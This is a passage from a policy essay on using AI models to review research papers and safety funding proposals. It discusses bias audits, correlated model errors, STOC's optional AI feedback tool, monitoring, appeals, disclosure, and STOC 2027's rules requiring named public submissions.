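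Human reviewers also have too many papers to review carefully. ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Unofficial AI review is already common. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* cites a detector that classified about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. An audited AI reviewer that can't see who wrote a paper would be better than an unknown number of chatbots used privately.

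The argument against letting AI decide holds even if human judges are no more accurate. TASTE's researchers agreed with one another barely more often than chance before they discussed the proposals. But they made different mistakes, so a project that one funder rejected could appeal to another. If every funder used the same model, its mistakes would affect the whole field, and an idea it undervalued might not get funded anywhere. An audit protects only against the cues somebody thought to test, so a test of names would miss a preference for one laboratory's research agenda.

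*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even advisory AI checks lead researchers to shift from unrewarded work, such as theory and exploration, to displays of rigour. In safety research, this could mean more tidy benchmark results and fewer attempts to work out what a benchmark leaves out.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, proposes that machines verify the experimental record and people judge from a short brief whether the work is worth pursuing. A paper would have to pass both checks. Critics could object that this rewards a good pitch, and Kostakos replies that an attractive brief would still fail if its claims didn't match the record. That would catch false claims but not a true result presented as more important than it is, so the people reading the briefs would also need protection from status cues and confident framing.

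Turner also wants an accountable person to decide what is important enough to publish. On present evidence, a safety funder can reasonably use AI to comment on proposals and, after auditing it, to provide one blinded review among several. Using AI to screen proposals is defensible only if people also read a random sample of those it rejects. The evidence doesn't support letting AI make the final decisions on funding safety research.

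STOC has already tried the most limited of these roles. Before the submission deadline for its 2026 conference, it offered authors an optional review by a Gemini-based tool that checked mathematical rigour. Woodruff explained in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the results were only for the authors' use and that the organisers did not pass them to the programme committee. If such a tool favoured famous authors, the bias could affect how helpful its comments were, but it could not directly affect the committee's decisions.

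### Monitoring, appeals and disclosure

A reviewer that passes an audit can still go wrong when the model, the prompt or the applicants change. The operator should keep a private set of test texts and repeat the audit whenever the model changes. Between audits, the operator can score some incoming proposals again under invented author lines and use only the blinded score for the decision. Over time, these extra scores provide a second audit on current material.

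People should also read rejected proposals chosen at random, without seeing the AI's score. If one in ten rejects deserved to pass, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of containing at least one of them. Biswas and colleagues took similar precautions at AAAI-26, inspecting the output for the first 30% of papers before processing the rest and logging every stage so that people could trace errors afterwards.

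*Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends that authors have a right to respond to AI reviews and that journals use AI only for tasks they can validate. King and Worthington suggest that authors submit an AI review produced with the journal's official prompt, along with a letter explaining where they disagree with it. The editor could compare that review with a second one produced with a private prompt, which authors couldn't tailor their papers to.

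An appeal should go to a person who hasn't seen the original score, since it could anchor their judgement. Appeals work well against factual mistakes, which authors can point out. They are poor at revealing prestige bias, because authors have nothing to compare their result with, and well-connected authors may be more willing to appeal. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't show that the reviewer is fair.

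Applicants should know which model reviewed their work, whether it saw their names, how its output was used and how it performed in the latest audit. The operator can publish the size of each gap while keeping the test texts secret. Human reviewers should also disclose their AI use, and Kim and colleagues suggest a form for doing so. Rules on reviewers' AI use vary even within one field. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that one leading finance journal lets referees draft reports with AI, while the publisher of another forbids them to upload any part of a manuscript.

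### Public submissions with names at STOC 2027

Other aims can conflict with blind review. STOC's 2027 rules, for example, require names and affiliations on the title page, and authors must post an identical copy on a public preprint server before the deadline. The conference also publishes a list of 1,665 papers with their authors. The organisers are worried about authors who generate papers with AI and don't understand them, and they want people to take responsibility for their work. Public submission also lets reviewers give papers to language models without breaking confidentiality.

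An operator could still remove the title page before giving a STOC paper to a model, but would also have to turn off search. The operator would need to repeat the recognition test with each new model, because later models may have learned from their training data who wrote the paper.

Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk in which at least one of them is visible. Production quality doesn't count, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A video can show that an author understands a proof, but it also shows who the author is and how confidently they speak. A safety funder that copied the idea should therefore use the video only to check the team and keep it away from whoever scores the proposal.
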